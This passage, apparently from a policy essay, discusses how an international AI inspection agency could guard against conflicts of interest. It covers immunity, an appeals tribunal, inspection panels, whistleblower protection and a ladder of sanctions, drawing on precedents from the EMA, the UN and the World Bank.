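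The AI agency should adopt the court's test for its own panels. A scientist running a safety trial for one developer should not help assess a competitor's model, even if she has shown no bias against it.

### Why there may be no court to go to

D & A Pharma could sue because the EU has its own courts. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Under a 1946 convention, nobody can sue the UN in a member state's courts unless the UN waives its immunity, and its officials are immune for what they do in their work. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 2016.

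An inspection agency needs some immunity, because without it a government could prosecute an inspector for failing a model made by one of its own companies. The UN Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN, but this rule leaves the decision to the head of the organisation under suspicion.

The best solution would be for member states to create a small tribunal in the founding treaty to hear developers' appeals against refusals. A developer with a licence won't complain that the agency was too lenient, so other member states and public-interest groups should also be able to challenge a licence before the tribunal if they have evidence of a conflict of interest.

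### Substitutes for a court

If governments will not accept a tribunal, they could still set up weaker checks.

| Check | What it does well | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics office | Answers questions and finds conflicts early | Its head may depend on the agency's head |
| Outside inspection panel | Investigates complaints from the public | The governing board may ignore its findings |
| Ombudsman | Gets withheld documents released | Usually cannot order anything |
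| Protected whistleblowing | Reveals what records leave out | Managers may retaliate |
| Regular outside evaluation | Finds problems that nobody complained about | The agency may choose a friendly evaluator |

The World Bank's inspection panel, created in 1993, is a good model for the AI agency's panel. People whom a Bank project has harmed can ask it to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. Its members may never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have no reason to favour the Bank in hope of a promotion. The AI agency should likewise bar its panel members from working for it afterwards, and should also bar them from taking jobs with developers.

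The European Medicines Agency's record suggests that outside checks work best together. According to Prescrire International's *Management of conflicts of interest at the EMA* (2025), a 2009 European Commission audit found that some team leaders had recently worked with companies whose drugs they were now responsible for. A French campaign group needed two years and a complaint to the European Ombudsman to get the audit released. The European Parliament then refused to approve the agency's accounts, partly because of the audit. The agency tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in 2012 but loosened them two years later. An evaluation every three years, published on a fixed date, would make such loosening easier to notice.

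In 2012, EU auditors also examined four agencies, including those for food and medicines, and found that none had managed conflicts of interest adequately (PharmaTimes' *EU auditors report on EMA conflict-of-interest record*). The agencies' own ethics staff either missed these failings or could not correct them.

Whistleblowers need a way to report outside the agency. In 2014, the UN human rights official Anders Kompass gave French authorities an internal report on soldiers sexually abusing children in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him the following year and cleared him only in January 2016. The AI agency's staff should be able to report directly to the inspection panel, which should be able to reverse a dismissal while it investigates. Member states should also protect whistleblowers at the developers, because a developer's offer of a secret payment may leave no evidence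 inside the agency.

### A ladder of sanctions

The European Medicines Agency's *Breach of trust procedure for competing interests and disclosure of confidential information* (2025) sets out steps that the AI agency could largely copy. An expert suspected of hiding an interest has 14 days to explain, and the EMA may suspend her if she doesn't. If she seems to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence, she gets a hearing before a special board, which can exclude her. The EMA can also review her past work, whether or not it punishes her, and must report suspected fraud to outside investigators.

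In 2025, the medicines agency investigated two experts who had failed to declare disqualifying interests. It decided that neither had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so neither faced a hearing. One gave up the interest and the other stopped working for the agency. This seems reasonable, but an agency short of experts will be tempted to call every omission innocent, so the AI agency should publish its reasons in each case.

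| Breach | Staff | Experts | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Correct the form | Correct the form | Correct the record |
| Carelessness | Written warning and removal from the file | Suspension | Public notice and a supervised retest at the firm's expense |
| Deliberate concealment | Dismissal and loss of held-back pay | Exclusion for up to ten years | Large fine |
| Bribery | Waiver of immunity and prosecution | Permanent exclusion and prosecution | Prosecution and a larger fine |

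Member states would have to collect the fines and bring the prosecutions. The fines also have to be large enough to make up for breaches that nobody discovers. If a developer expects to gain $100 million from a hidden payment and has a 33% chance of being caught, a fine of less than about $300 million would leave it with an expected profit. For a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $300 million fine is 1.5% of that revenue.

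### When the suspect is the agency's head or a powerful state

At the medicines agency, an expert who loses her case appeals to the executive director, who also chooses the members of the board that judged her. That procedure would not work if the director were the suspect. If the head of the AI agency is suspected of a breach, the agency's inspection panel should investigate, the head should stand aside in the meantime, and the governing board should decide on dismissal.

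Governing boards can be reluctant to act on reported breaches. In 2021, a law firm hired by the World Bank reported that senior managers, including Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to improve China's position in a 2017 ranking of countries by their business rules. When the ranking was being prepared, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Georgieva, who led the International Monetary Fund by the time of the report, denied wrongdoing. The Fund's board kept her, saying that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role.

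A powerful member state is harder to sanction, because the agency can't dismiss it and may need its money. But the other states can at least stop it from suppressing a report. On the hypothetical board of 30 states, the panel's findings could take effect unless two-thirds of the other 29 voted to reject them, so the accused state would need 20 allies to block them. If the findings instead needed approval by the same majority, ten allies would be enough. The panel should also publish its findings before the vote.

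### Accusations as a weapon

Firms and governments that want a weak agency can also accuse it of capture or misconduct. In 2002, the United States accused José Bustani, the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of mismanagement, and member states voted to remove him. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. In 2003, after he had been replaced, an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages.

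Companies can use conflicts of interest in the same way. Prescrire International notes that health campaigners had pressed the medicines agency for stricter rules for a decade without success. Once drug companies had used experts' conflicts to challenge refusals, the agency took only a few months to propose such rules. A developer could even create a conflict by giving a grant to a strict expert's university, and then demand her removal. The AI agency should ignore money that an expert neither sought nor benefits from.

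The agency can limit such abuse by requiring more proof for more serious consequences. It should need only legitimate doubt about an expert's impartiality to replace her and repeat the work, because doing so imposes little burden and doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. It should have to show that she acted deliberately or with gross negligence before punishing her. Anyone who claims that developers have captured the agency should have to meet all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

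A refusal should also stay in force while new experts repeat the assessment. After the Hopveus judgment, the European Medicines Agency's *Hopveus* records, the Commission sent the file back to the agency. The judgment did not itself put the drug on the market. If the most a developer can win is a fair second assessment, it has little reason to invent a conflict of interest.

Proof of capture does not by itself justify abolishing the agency. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, in which it would be better to remove or completely replace the regulator. They admit that their high standard for diagnosing capture may miss some real cases, but think false diagnoses are far more common. If industry pressure caused the agency to miss three out of ten dangerous models, it would still stop the other seven,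 and a government that wanted to close it should have to explain who would stop them instead.
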